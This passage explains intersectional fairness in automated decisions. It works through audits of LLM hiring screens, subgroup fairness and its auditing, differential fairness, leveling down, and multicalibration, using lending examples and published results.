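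Wilson explained in Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* that Black men fared worst and that the models never favored them over white men. The marginal results alone suggest that Black women would fare worst. The percentages record how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so they cannot be converted into gaps in selection rates. They do show that an employer who responded to the marginal results by protecting Black women first would have prioritized the wrong group.

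A larger and more recent audit reports gaps only for race and sex separately. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, whether to call back fictitious applicants for about 6,000 real US job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Every later model either had no significant gap by race or favored Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Of the 12 later models with results by sex, ten favored women, by up to 5.80 points, and two had no significant gap.

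Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also found slight preferences for women and non-white candidates. They suspect that developers caused these preferences in the later stages of training by trying to correct earlier biases.

Gao and colleagues created profiles for all four combinations of race and sex, so their data could reveal an interaction. Their published counts only limit how large it could be. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap by race or by sex. The sex comparison used 48,048 pairs, each a man and a woman of the same race, with half the pairs Black and half white. Only the man got a callback in 1,738 pairs, and only the woman did in 1,684. The interaction would be largest if all 1,738 pairs were white and all 1,684 were Black. White men's callback rate would then be 7.2 percentage points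 higher than white women's, and Black women's would be 7.0 points higher than Black men's, while the overall gap between men and women would still be 0.11 points.

Nothing suggests that the real gaps are that large, but the marginal results for GPT-5.4-mini do not rule out a large hidden gap between the sexes. For Google's Gemma-4-31B, the corresponding counts are only 499 and 586, so the difference between men and women of one race cannot exceed about 2.4 points.

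### How far names can be trusted

In two experiments with GPT-3.5, An and colleagues found that the model favored women, while Gao and colleagues found that it favored men. One team asked for a score from 0 to 100, and the other asked for a yes or no and got "yes" 91% of the time. The names, résumés and jobs also differed. A gap of one or two points may therefore depend as much on the experiment as on the model, so a company cannot assume that a published gap applies to its own prompt.

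The order in which a model sees applicants can affect its choice far more than their names do. According to *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of comparisons between a man and a woman, but it chose whichever candidate was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Scoring each applicant separately avoids this, although the wording of the prompt can still change the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit of hiring, lending and medical triage in which ties and order preferences rivaled the demographic effects. It also describes mixed results from India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another swapped names in interview transcripts and found no significant effect of caste, gender or region.

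Adding a name to a résumé can change its score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. For an underqualified applicant to a fraud-related job, one Gemini model gave résumés with Black, Hispanic and white names lower scores than the nameless version. For jobs in finance and human resources, a Claude model gave all three groups higher scores than the nameless version. An auditor who didn't compare the named groups with one another could mistake either result for a racial effect.

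Using names to signal race and sex is a particular problem for intersectional findings. Names can also suggest age, social class or religion, and some are rarer than others, which is why Wilson and Caliskan controlled for frequency. A comparison of Black and white applicants averages over several lists of names, but the result for Black men depends on one list. If a model associates some of the names on that list with poverty, the resulting penalty affects only Black men and looks like an interaction of race and sex. Repeating the experiment with a different list would help to show whether the penalty comes from the particular names or from such an interaction.

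Even with a perfect set of names, a test that varies only names would measure only how names affect the model's output. Real applicants also differ in their schools, careers and test results, which can be related to race and sex. Fortune (2026) reported on a Stanford study that found racial disparities among real applicants assessed by Pymetrics, a company that scores people on computer games. Pymetrics reuses an applicant's scores for up to 330 days, so a low score can affect applications to several employers.

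Gaps in different jobs can also cancel out when an audit pools the results. Researchers whose study of AI hiring appeared in China Daily gave the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance. The pooled recommendation rates could be equal for every combination of race and sex, which would hide the gap in finance.

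## Requiring parity in every subgroup

To remedy gerrymandering, Kearns and colleagues propose subgroup fairness, which requires approximate parity in every subgroup from a large class chosen in advance. (Multicalibration applies the same idea to scores instead of decisions.) Exact parity in thousands of groups would be unrealistic because some contain only a handful of people, so the definition allows small groups to deviate further from the average than large ones.

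### How group size enters the definition

Let G be the class of subgroups, each picked out by a rule g with g(x) = 1 for its members. A lender satisfies statistical-parity subgroup fairness at level γ if, for every g in G,

P(g(x) = 1) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g(x) = 1)| ≤ γ

The left side is the group's share of the population times the distance between its approval rate and the overall rate. At the lender that approves only Black men and white women, it equals 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for Black women and 0 for every marginal group.

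The score times the total number of applicants is how many approvals a group has above or below what the overall rate would give it. The lender described earlier had 1,000 applicants and equalized its approval rates by race and by sex at 40%. It approved 90 of 300 Black women, 30 fewer than the 120 it would have approved at 40%, so their score is 0.03. It approved 70 of 100 Black men, 30 more than it would have at 40%, so their score is also 0.03. The scores match even though Black men's approval rate is 30 percentage points above the overall rate and Black women's is only 10 points below it.

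At γ = 0.005, a group that makes up 10% of the population can have a gap of up to 5 percentage points, and one that makes up 1% can have a gap of up to 50 points. If the overall approval rate is 50%, the lender could refuse every member of the smaller group and still pass.

Low approval rates weaken the test too. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) prove that a group's score equals the approval rate times the refusal rate, times the difference between the group's share of approved applicants and its share of refused ones. Since that difference cannot exceed 1, an employer that hires 1% of applicants cannot score above 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. It would pass at γ = 0.01 even if it hired only white men.

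The second version of subgroup fairness compares false positive rates:

P(g(x) = 1, Y = 0) × |P(D = 1 | Y = 0) − P(D = 1 | g(x) = 1, Y = 0)| ≤ γ

Here the weight is the share of the population that belongs to the group and has Y = 0. If half the members of a 10% group have Y = 0, the weight is 0.05, and γ = 0.005 allows a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 5. Replacing Y = 0 with Y = 1 gives a subgroup version of equal opportunity. In the original table of 1,000 applicants, the lender approves 68% of all applicants who would repay but 46% of the 156 Black women who would repay, so the weighted gap for these women is about 0.035.

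### Auditing as a prediction problem

Checking one subgroup takes a subtraction and a multiplication, but there may be many subgroups. For each yes/no attribute, a conjunction can require "yes", require "no" or ignore the attribute, so ten attributes give 3^10 = 59,049 conjunctions and twenty give about 3.5 billion. One of the census datasets that Němeček and colleagues use has 12 protected attributes, most with more than two values, and about 56 million conjunctions.

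Kearns and colleagues avoid going through such a list by treating the audit as a prediction problem. An auditor sees only the applicants' protected attributes and tries to guess the lender's decisions. If every subgroup has the same approval rate, the attributes don't help. But if the lender refuses Black women unusually often, the guess "refused if a Black woman, approved otherwise" is right more often than a coin toss. For the lender that approves only Black men and white women, this guess is right about every subgroup except white men, so it is 75% accurate.

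When the lender approves exactly half of all applicants, the relation is exact. For a group with a below-average approval rate, the accuracy of guessing "refused" for members and "approved" for everyone else is

1/2 + 2 × the group's score

For Black women this is 0.5 + 2 × 0.125 = 0.75. For a group with an above-average rate, the auditor swaps the two guesses. The worst-treated subgroup is therefore the one whose rule best predicts the decisions, and an ordinary learning algorithm can search for it. This audit does not enumerate groups by brute force, although *Achieving Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness by Constructing a Maximal Correlation Latent Space* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) states that all earlier work on intersectional fairness does.

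For lenders with a 50% approval rate, Kearns and colleagues prove that auditing is equivalent to a problem called weak agnostic learning. "Agnostic" means that no rule in the class has to fit the data perfectly. "Weak" means that if some rule beats a coin toss by a certain margin, the algorithm only has to find one that beats it by a smaller margin. An efficient algorithm for either problem would yield one for the other, with some loss in the margin. The same holds for false positive rates if the auditor looks only at people with Y = 0.

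Computer scientists had already shown that agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, so the equivalence means that auditing is too. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every population, even for simple classes of subgroups such as those defined by conjunctions or linear threshold rules. A linear threshold rule adds up a person's attributes with weights and selects everyone whose total exceeds a cutoff.

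In practice, methods such as logistic regression often learn well on real data despite these hardness results. The equivalence applies to each dataset separately, so a method that solves the learning problem on one dataset can also audit that dataset. If a method without guarantees finds a subgroup with a score above γ, anyone can verify the violation, but if it finds nothing, a violation may still exist.

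### A game between a Learner and an Auditor

To train a fair model, Kearns and colleagues look for the lowest error rate that satisfies the constraint for every subgroup. They treat this as a zero-sum game between two programs. The Learner picks a model. The Auditor picks a subgroup and says whether its false positive rate is too high or too low, or else picks no subgroup at all. The Learner tries to minimize, and the Auditor to maximize,

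error + C × (the subgroup's score − γ)

The constant C limits how heavily the Auditor can penalize a violation. In the version they ran, called Fictitious Play, the game goes as follows:

1. The Learner trains the most accurate model it can, ignoring fairness.
2. The Auditor looks for the subgroup with the largest violation, averaged over all the Learner's models so far. If it finds none above γ, it adds no penalty.
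3. The Learner trains a new model that minimizes error plus the average of all the penalties so far.
4. The programs repeat steps 2 and 3, usually for thousands of rounds.

The result is a mixture of all the models. The system picks one at random for each new case, so two identical applicants can get different decisions.

Step 3 is an ordinary training problem in which some mistakes count more than others. Suppose C is 10 and the Auditor puts the full penalty on a subgroup that has too many false positives and contains 20% of the people with Y = 0. A false positive normally counts as one error. Under the paper's formula, a false positive inside the subgroup now counts as nine, while one outside it reduces the Learner's loss as much as a correct positive prediction does. The Learner can therefore narrow the gap by making fewer false positives in the subgroup or more outside it.

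Kearns and colleagues prove that another version of the game gets close to the best fair model in a polynomial number of rounds, provided both programs can solve their own training problems perfectly. But for 1,994 records, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6.6 million rounds, each with many training runs. Fictitious Play needs only one training run per program per round, but it is guaranteed only to converge eventually. They also set C to 10 in their experiments, and at that value their theorem allows violations of γ + 0.1. That is far too loose to be useful when γ is 0.005, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

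### Results on four datasets

Kearns and colleagues first tried the algorithm on Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 American communities. The model predicted whether a community was in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive was a lower-crime community labeled high-crime. The researchers chose 18 protected attributes, mostly about race, such as the racial makeup of residents and the police force. Both programs used linear threshold rules.

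Most runs had stabilized by about 8,000 rounds. The best available trade-offs ranged from an error of 0.12 with an unfairness of 0.025 to an error of 0.21 with no unfairness. A model that predicted low crime everywhere would also have no unfairness, but an error of 0.30. Removing all detected unfairness therefore halved the trained model's advantage in error over that trivial rule.

In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues added three datasets and asked whether training for marginal fairness would be enough. For comparison, they measured subgroup unfairness in models trained with one marginal method, which Agarwal and colleagues had published the same year.

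| Dataset | Records | Prediction | Protected attributes | Subgroup unfairness after marginal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | High violent crime | 18 | Clearly higher than after subgroup training |
| Law School | 2,053 | Passing the bar exam | 4 | About the same |
| Adult | 2,021 | Income of $50,000 or more | 3 | Considerably higher |
| Student | 396 | Course performance | 5 | Higher, and unrelated to marginal unfairness |

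On three of the four datasets, a standard method left subgroup gaps that the new algorithm could reduce, even though nobody had designed the models to hide them. The exception was Law School. Its small number of protected attributes does not seem to explain this, since Adult has even fewer and still shows a large difference.

Enforcing subgroup fairness raised error by different amounts across datasets. On the Communities and Crime dataset, unfairness fell from 0.026 to under 0.005 as error rose from 0.12 to 0.16. On the Student dataset, the subgroup algorithm removed all detected unfairness while raising error by about two percentage points. The marginal method raised error by more than three points and never reduced unfairness below 0.002.

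Kearns and colleagues describe the improvement on Communities and Crime as a fall from a 26-point gap to less than 5 points for a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population. This is accurate only if every community in the subgroup is lower-crime, because the weight counts only those communities. If the subgroup contained 10% of all communities and the usual 70% of its communities were lower-crime, the same scores would mean a fall from about 37 points to 7.

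The algorithm did not always converge. On the Adult dataset, its error and unfairness were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds, though some of the models it produced offered good trade-offs. A few times the marginal method beat the subgroup algorithm at subgroup fairness, which could not happen if both methods trained perfectly.

All these results are in-sample, meaning that Kearns and colleagues measured error and unfairness on the training records. They chose to study the algorithm's behavior rather than its performance on new cases, so the experiments don't show how much of the fairness would carry over. With 396 students or 18 attributes, fairness on new cases could differ considerably.

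The reported unfairness is also only a lower bound, because the Auditor may have missed a worse subgroup. To check the Auditor, Kearns and colleagues reran the Communities and Crime experiment with just two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested 400 subgroups by brute force. The worst score fell from 0.028 to below 0.0028 in 1,301 rounds. The initial model had wrongly labeled mostly white communities as high-crime more often than mostly Black ones. By round 7 this difference had reversed, and it kept switching direction as it faded. The check supports the Auditor's reliability, but only for two attributes.

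### Finding the worst subgroup exactly

With more attributes, the Auditor does miss worse subgroups. Němeček and colleagues compared GerryFair, software that implements the Learner–Auditor game, with mixed-integer optimization, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. For a conjunction, each unknown is 1 if the rule includes a particular attribute value, such as "woman", and 0 otherwise. A solver divides the possible rules into branches, calculates the highest score each branch could contain, and discards any branch that cannot contain a worse subgroup than the worst found so far. If the solver finishes, it has proved that no worse subgroup exists in that sample.

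They searched samples of 50,000 people from five US census datasets for bias in the recorded outcomes. Among linear threshold subgroups, the solver consistently found higher unfairness than GerryFair did, so an auditor using GerryFair could declare a system fair at level γ when a violation exists. The solver ran out of time before it could prove that the linear subgroups it found were the most unfair, but it completed the search for conjunctions within ten minutes.

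Conjunctions are also easier to interpret than linear rules. On data about travel time to work, the most unequally treated group defined by a conjunction was white women. The corresponding linear rule was a weighted sum of 18 features, and it is hard to tell from the formula whom it covers.

The same approach can train models. The solver starts without fairness constraints. In each round, it finds the most unfairly treated subgroup, adds a constraint for it alone and solves the problem again. In the experiments it never needed more than 47 constraints, even with millions of possible subgroups. The models lost little accuracy and stayed within γ on the training data. On new data, which Kearns and colleagues had not tested, violations were usually above γ but mostly below 1.5γ. The main drawback is that the solver struggles with anything more complex than linear models and short sets of rules,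 which it can handle within a few hours.

### Differential fairness

Better search does not help small groups, because the definition gives them less weight. Giuliani and Lombardi object that the smallest communities are often the most marginalized. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) make the same objection in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, with an example. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the majority and 10% of a minority. The measured disparity is 0.175 if the minority is half of the population but only 0.007 if it is 1%, although the lender still approves just 10% of its members.

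Their alternative, differential fairness, compares cells directly and ignores their size. For every pair of cells i and j and every decision d, it requires

e^(−ε) ≤ P(D = d | cell i) / P(D = d | cell j) ≤ e^ε

If ε is 0, all cells have the same rate. The four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = 0.223, because e^(−0.223) is 0.8. The lender in the original table approves 70% of Black men and 30% of Black women, a ratio of 2.33, so its ε is 0.85.

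The definition also covers refusals, which makes it stricter than the four-fifths rule. A lender that approves 99% of one cell and 98% of another easily passes that rule, but it refuses the second cell twice as often, which gives an ε of 0.69.

Foulds and colleagues prove that a bound on the cells also holds for every marginal group and every combination of attributes, because each marginal rate is an average of cell rates. In the original table, ε is 0.85 for the cells, 0.60 for sex alone and 0.41 for race alone. Subgroup fairness lacks this property because shortfalls add up. Black women are 66 approvals short and white women 4, so women as a whole are 70 short and score higher than either cell. An auditor who uses subgroup fairness must therefore include the marginal groups in the class.

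Other researchers have applied the same kind of comparison to different statistics. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) describes versions of differential fairness for equal opportunity and equalized odds. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) divides the lowest subgroup value of any chosen metric by the highest, so 1 means equality. The lender's approval rates give 30/70, or 0.43.

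Foulds and colleagues trained models on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset about which criminal defendants reoffend. This table converts their values of ε into the largest ratio between two cells:

| | Accuracy | Ratio in predicted probabilities | Ratio in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ordinary training | 83.9% | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Adult, subgroup fairness (γ = 0) | 83.5% | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Adult, differential fairness (ε = 0) | 81.1% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
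| COMPAS, ordinary training | 70.0% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS, subgroup fairness (γ = 0) | 69.0% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| COMPAS, differential fairness (ε = 0) | 68.6% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Differential fairness greatly reduced the inequality in predicted probabilities on both datasets. In the model's yes-or-no decisions on Adult, however, one cell was still five times as likely as another to get a particular outcome. Small differences in probability can become large differences in decisions if many people are close to the cutoff. The accuracy figures also understate how much performance fell, since the F1 score, which measures how well a model picks out the positive cases, dropped from 0.60 to 0.47 on Adult.

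Removing the size weights also means that a few people can determine the result, and rates in small cells are hard to estimate. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that no method can guarantee fairness for every subgroup when data are limited. They enforce parity only in cells above a minimum size, and add all the marginal groups, such as women or Black people, so that members of tiny cells still have some protection. This avoids promising more than the data can support, but it protects the smallest cells even less than discounting them by size does.

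### Leveling down

Subgroup fairness and differential fairness measure only gaps, which a lender can close by treating the better-off groups worse. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this leveling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. They object to losses that equalize two numbers without helping the disadvantaged group. In cancer screening, for example, a hospital could equalize detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it currently serves best.

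Whether parity leads to leveling down depends on what else the lender wants. If the lender in the original table must approve every cell at the same rate and wants as few wrong predictions as possible, it will choose 65%, which it reaches mostly by approving more women. Approving someone with a 40% chance of repaying adds 0.2 expected mistakes, while refusing someone with an 80% chance adds 0.6.

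But suppose the lender wants profit and breaks even when the chance of repayment is 75%. A default then loses much more than a repaid loan earns, so the lender will choose 30%, the current rate for Black women. Its γ and ε both fall to zero, even though it makes 220 fewer loans to people with an 80% chance of repaying and no additional Black women get loans.

But if a bank has money for only 520 loans, it can lend to more Black women only by lending to fewer other people. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not count this as leveling down, because some people gain from what others lose.

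Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, show that differential fairness can prefer a model that is worse for everyone. Suppose one model has true positive rates of 50% for its worst-off group and 60% for its best-off group, and another has 65% and 95%. The first counts as fairer because its ratio of best-off to worst-off rates is smaller. They add that overall accuracy may not reveal the problem, because when there are many groups, most people are in neither the best-off nor the worst-off group.

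They tested four fairness methods on a model that predicted whether people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, were smiling. Ordinary training gave false positive rates of 8% for the best-off cell and 36% for the worst-off. FairGrad, which reweights groups during training, raised these to 14% and 39%, yet ε improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34, though this could be chance. Adversarial training, which penalizes a model if a second model can work out people's protected attributes from it, lowered the rates to 7% and 32%, so fairness methods do not have to raise error rates.

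Maheshwari and colleagues report that most methods level down, but they count a method as leveling down if it makes either the best-off or the worst-off cell worse off than ordinary training does. This definition includes a method that helped the worst-off cell by two points and hurt the best-off cell by one, which many people would consider a good trade.

Their results with more protected attributes are more worrying for intersectional fairness. With one protected attribute on CelebA, the best method improved the worst-off group's result by 0.26 compared with ordinary training. With four, the improvement was only 0.03. They attribute the worst-off group's worsening results to having fewer training examples per cell.

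As a remedy, they propose a new score, where lower is fairer, that averages two quantities: the error rate of the worst-off group, and the lowest group error rate divided by the highest. The first quantity penalizes harm to the worst-off group. But the second equals 1 when all groups have the same error rate and falls as the lowest rate drops relative to the highest, so the score discourages leveling down partly by rewarding inequality.

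### Helping the worst-off group directly

Worst-group criteria drop the comparison between groups. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) minimizes the highest error rate of any group instead of equalizing the rates, and reports datasets on which this is clearly better. Harming a better-off group brings no benefit under this criterion. *M²FGB* (2025) states more precisely that if the training problem is convex (roughly, it has no misleading local optima), the solution never makes a privileged group worse off unless an unprivileged one gains.

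The worst-group criterion may also change nothing. In the original table, the lender's error rate is 34% for Black women and between 26% and 30% for the other cells. The lender approves applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and refuses those with a 40% chance, which is already the most accurate choice for each given the score. No decision rule based on that score can reduce the 34%, so approval rates of 30% for Black women and 70% for Black men satisfy the criterion. *OxonFair* (2024), which presents a fairness toolkit, describes the same situation, in which ordinary training is already optimal for the worst-off group and training specifically for that group gives indistinguishable results.

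Measuring harm differently would change the answer, but not always sensibly. For example, if harm means refusing good borrowers, the lender can eliminate it by approving everyone. Diana and colleagues therefore let users trade off the worst group's result against overall accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead recommend minimum rates, which set a floor for every group and require no change for groups already above it. Suppose the lender must approve at least 60% of the good borrowers in each cell. The rate is already 79% for white men, 67% for white women and 82% for Black men, but it is 46% for Black women. The lender can reach the floor by approving 55 more Black women who each have a 40% chance of repaying. About 22 of them would repay and 33 would default. No applicant loses a loan, but the defaults hurt both the lender and the borrowers who default, and someone has to justify setting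 the floor at 60% rather than 50% or 80%.

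## Requiring calibrated predictions in every subgroup

A lender can also check whether the scores behind its decisions are calibrated, meaning that they match actual repayment rates, within each race, sex or cell. But calibrated scores can still be unfair to many members of a group.

In the original table of 1,000 applicants, 90 Black women have an 80% chance of repaying and 210 have a 40% chance, so 156 of the 300, or 52%, repay. Suppose the lender stops examining their applications closely and gives every Black woman a score of 0.52. The score is perfectly calibrated for Black women. But if the lender approves only people with scores above 0.6, it now refuses all 300, including the 90 it used to approve.

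*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a way to discriminate while satisfying calibration. It can happen without malice, for example when a lender that earns most of its profit elsewhere puts less effort into predicting who will repay within a poorer group.

Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group from a large class of overlapping groups. The rules that define these groups can use any of an applicant's data, not only protected attributes. For example, the class might contain every group defined by four conditions, such as Black women with savings and a steady job. The extra data is needed here because the 90 good prospects have the same race and sex as the other 210.

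### The definition

A score R is calibrated on a group S, within a tolerance α, if

|P(Y = 1 | R = v, person in S) − v| ≤ α, for every score v

after leaving out at most a share α of the group. The exception covers scores that very few members have. The score is multicalibrated if this holds for every group in the class. With α = 0.05, between 65% and 75% of the people with a score of 0.7 must repay, whether they are Black women, homeowners or women under 30 with savings.

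Subgroup fairness gives small groups more leeway, but this definition applies the same tolerance to every group, regardless of size. In practice, however, the learning algorithm needs a minimum group size and ignores smaller groups.

As with subgroup fairness, the class of groups has to be limited in advance, or only a perfect predictor could pass. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups the lender could have identified from the data it had when making the prediction.

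### Two rounds of correction

The algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues propose repeatedly finds and fixes errors:

1. Give everyone a score of 0.5, or start with the scores from an existing model.
2. Look for a group and a score level at which the average score differs too much from the share of people who repay.
3. Shift the scores of those people by the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no large error remains.

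Suppose the lender starts by predicting 0.52 for every Black woman, and the class contains two groups, Black women and Black women with savings. Of the 300 Black women, 120 have savings, and 84 of those repay.

| Round | People whose scores change | Number | Old score | Share who repay | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black women with savings | 120 | 0.52 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | Black women who still have a score of 0.52 | 180 | 0.52 | 40% | 0.40 |

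Before the first round, the score of 0.52 was correct for Black women as a whole. Raising the savers' scores leaves only women without savings at 0.52, and 72 of these 180 (40%) repay. The first correction therefore creates the error that the second one fixes, so the algorithm has to keep rechecking groups it has already passed.

After the second round, both groups are calibrated and the algorithm stops. With a cutoff of 0.6, the lender now approves the 120 savers. They include all 90 of the women with an 80% chance of repaying, but also 30 with a 40% chance. The algorithm cannot separate the 30 from the 90 because no group in the class contains one set without the other.

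### Why the corrections do not reduce accuracy

Squared error is the square of the difference between a person's score and the outcome, which is 1 for repayment and 0 for default. Moving n people's scores by δ to match their actual repayment rate lowers their total squared error by nδ². The first round lowers the total by 120 × 0.18², or about 3.9, and the second by 180 × 0.12², or about 2.6. The total for the 300 women falls from 74.9 to 68.4.

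This also proves that the algorithm stops, because every correction removes at least a minimum amount of error and the total error cannot fall below zero. The guarantee is loose, though, and allows up to 400,000 corrections with a tolerance of 0.1, score levels 0.1 wide and groups of at least 10% of the population.

Parity constraints can instead increase squared error. Black men repay 68% of the time and Black women 52%, so a calibrated score is 0.16 higher on average for Black men. Adding 0.16 to every Black woman's score would close that gap, but it would raise the total squared error for Black women by 300 × 0.16², or about 7.7, which is more than the two corrections removed. A lender that knew every applicant's true probability of repaying would satisfy multicalibration for any class of groups but would usually violate parity.

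Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a lender can start from any model and obtain a multicalibrated one whose average squared error is higher by less than 6α. This allowance, which covers the tolerance and the rounding of scores into levels, is not always negligible. At α = 0.01 it is 0.06, while the two corrections lowered the average error for Black women by only about 0.02. But the same proof shows that if multicalibration changes a model's predictions substantially, it must improve them.

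Finding the errors is the harder problem. The basic algorithm checks every group in turn, which is impractical when there are millions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that learning a multicalibrated score is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the problem that also makes parity audits hard in the worst case.

Measuring an existing score's multicalibration error can take more computation than learning a new multicalibrated score. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves this for some classes of groups, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. This matters to a regulator who has to assess a lender's model. A stricter version, called swap multicalibration, lets the auditor pick a different group at each score level and is easier to check. A regulator could require it, but would then reject some scores that satisfy ordinary multicalibration.

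### The conflict with equal error rates

The lender's original scores of 0.8 and 0.4 are calibrated in all four race-by-sex cells, and so in every subgroup that race and sex can define. Yet its approval rate and true positive rate are both far higher for Black men than for Black women. Multicalibration therefore does not guarantee any form of subgroup parity.

A better score would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Suppose the lender manages to approve 75% of the good borrowers among both Black women and Black men, and 80% of the people it approves in each group still repay:

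| | Would repay | Would default | Approved, repay | Approved, default | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 156 | 144 | 117 | about 29 | 20% |
| Black men | 68 | 32 | 51 | about 13 | 40% |

In both groups the lender approves one defaulter for every four good borrowers. But Black men have fewer defaulters relative to good borrowers, so the lender approves a larger share of their defaulters, which gives them a higher false positive rate. The lender can equalize the false positive rates only by letting the true positive rates or the approved borrowers' chances of repayment differ between the groups.

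The conflict also exists for scores without any cutoff. Let b be the share of a group that repays, x the average score of those who repay and y the average score of those who default. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

bx + (1 − b)y = b

If two groups have different values of b but the same x and y, then x must be 1 and y must be 0, which means the predictions are perfect. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues credit this impossibility result to Kleinberg and colleagues, Chouldechova, and others.

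Hébert-Johnson and colleagues side with calibration, and illustrate why with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts matched how often it rained in each city, but the mayor of A complains that A's sunny days were given a much higher chance of rain than B's. The researchers answer that nobody could have told A's sunny days from its rainy ones in advance. The lender could say the same about the 84 Black women it wrongly refuses, because their scores are identical to those of 126 Black women who would default.

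The comparison is more convincing for medicine than for credit. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, so a genetic testing company would harm Ashkenazi customers by lowering their risk estimates to equalize error rates. Loan repayment, however, depends on wages and savings, which past discrimination may have reduced. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may be justified in such cases and suggest applying it to a multicalibrated score.

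*Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (2022) develops that combination. The best way to turn such a score into decisions that meet a range of fairness constraints is to use a cutoff that depends on one number per group, even when groups overlap. With ten yes/no attributes, a lender that wanted parity for the 20 marginal groups would have to set 20 numbers instead of a separate cutoff for each of 1,024 cells.

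### How much data multicalibration needs

Plain calibration needs little data because a lender can achieve it by giving everyone the average repayment rate. Estimating one average to within ε takes about 1/ε² records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the number of groups may grow as the lender seeks more precision. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the difference is:

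| Target error ε | Plain calibration | Multicalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 8,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

These numbers show how the data requirement grows with precision, but not how many records a particular lender needs. For ten times the precision, a lender needs 100 times as much data for plain calibration and 1,000 times as much for multicalibration.

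The extra factor appears because some classes of groups rule out averaging over large numbers of people. The hard cases in the proof have roughly 1/ε kinds of applicant. The lender has to estimate the repayment rate for each kind to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² records per kind. The cases are otherwise simple, with one feature and an outcome that becomes steadily more likely as the feature increases.

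If the set of groups is fixed, the number of records required goes back to about 1/ε², but with a large multiplier. A set of k groups can divide the population into as many as 2^k parts, and the lender can estimate an average for each part. For ten groups, this takes about 1,024/ε² records, which is less than 1/ε³ only when ε is below about 0.001.

The error measure in these results is also less strict for small groups than the original definition. Each group's calibration gaps are added up across all score levels, weighted by the share of the whole population they affect, and the error is the largest total for any group. At ε = 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population therefore passes regardless of its members' scores.

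By the same measure, the original algorithm needed about 1/ε⁷ records. The first methods to reach 1/ε³ produced randomized scores. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, reached the same rate with a fixed score for each applicant.

Those methods go through the groups one by one. If there are too many groups to list, the lender has to search them with a learning algorithm, and Okoroafor shows that this can also require more data. The number of records needed rises from about 1/ε³ + d/ε² to about d/ε³, where d is the VC dimension of the class. When d is 100 and ε is 0.01, that is an increase from 2 million to 100 million records.

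Calibrated multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that needs fewer records. It requires calibration in the population as a whole, but within each group only that the average score match the average outcome. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) prove in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* that this takes about 1/ε^2.5 records with randomized scores, or 100,000 instead of a million at ε = 0.01.

The weaker requirement can still miss serious errors. Suppose 51 of the 90 Black women with a score of 0.8 repay (57%), and 105 of the 210 with a score of 0.4 (50%). Their average score still equals their repayment rate of 52%, and opposite errors among other applicants can keep the scores calibrated overall. But the scores provide almost no information about which Black women will repay.

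Predicting more than one quantity takes more data. A hospital might want to predict both a patient's expected length of stay and how much it could vary. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) show in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* that predicting k linked quantities of this kind takes about 1/ε^(k+2) records, so predicting two takes about 1/ε⁴.

### Multicalibration at Meta

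The largest reported deployment is at Meta. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that the company uses in hundreds of production models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. Meta's engineers often struggled to define the groups they wanted to protect, so the method needs only a list of features, such as age and country.

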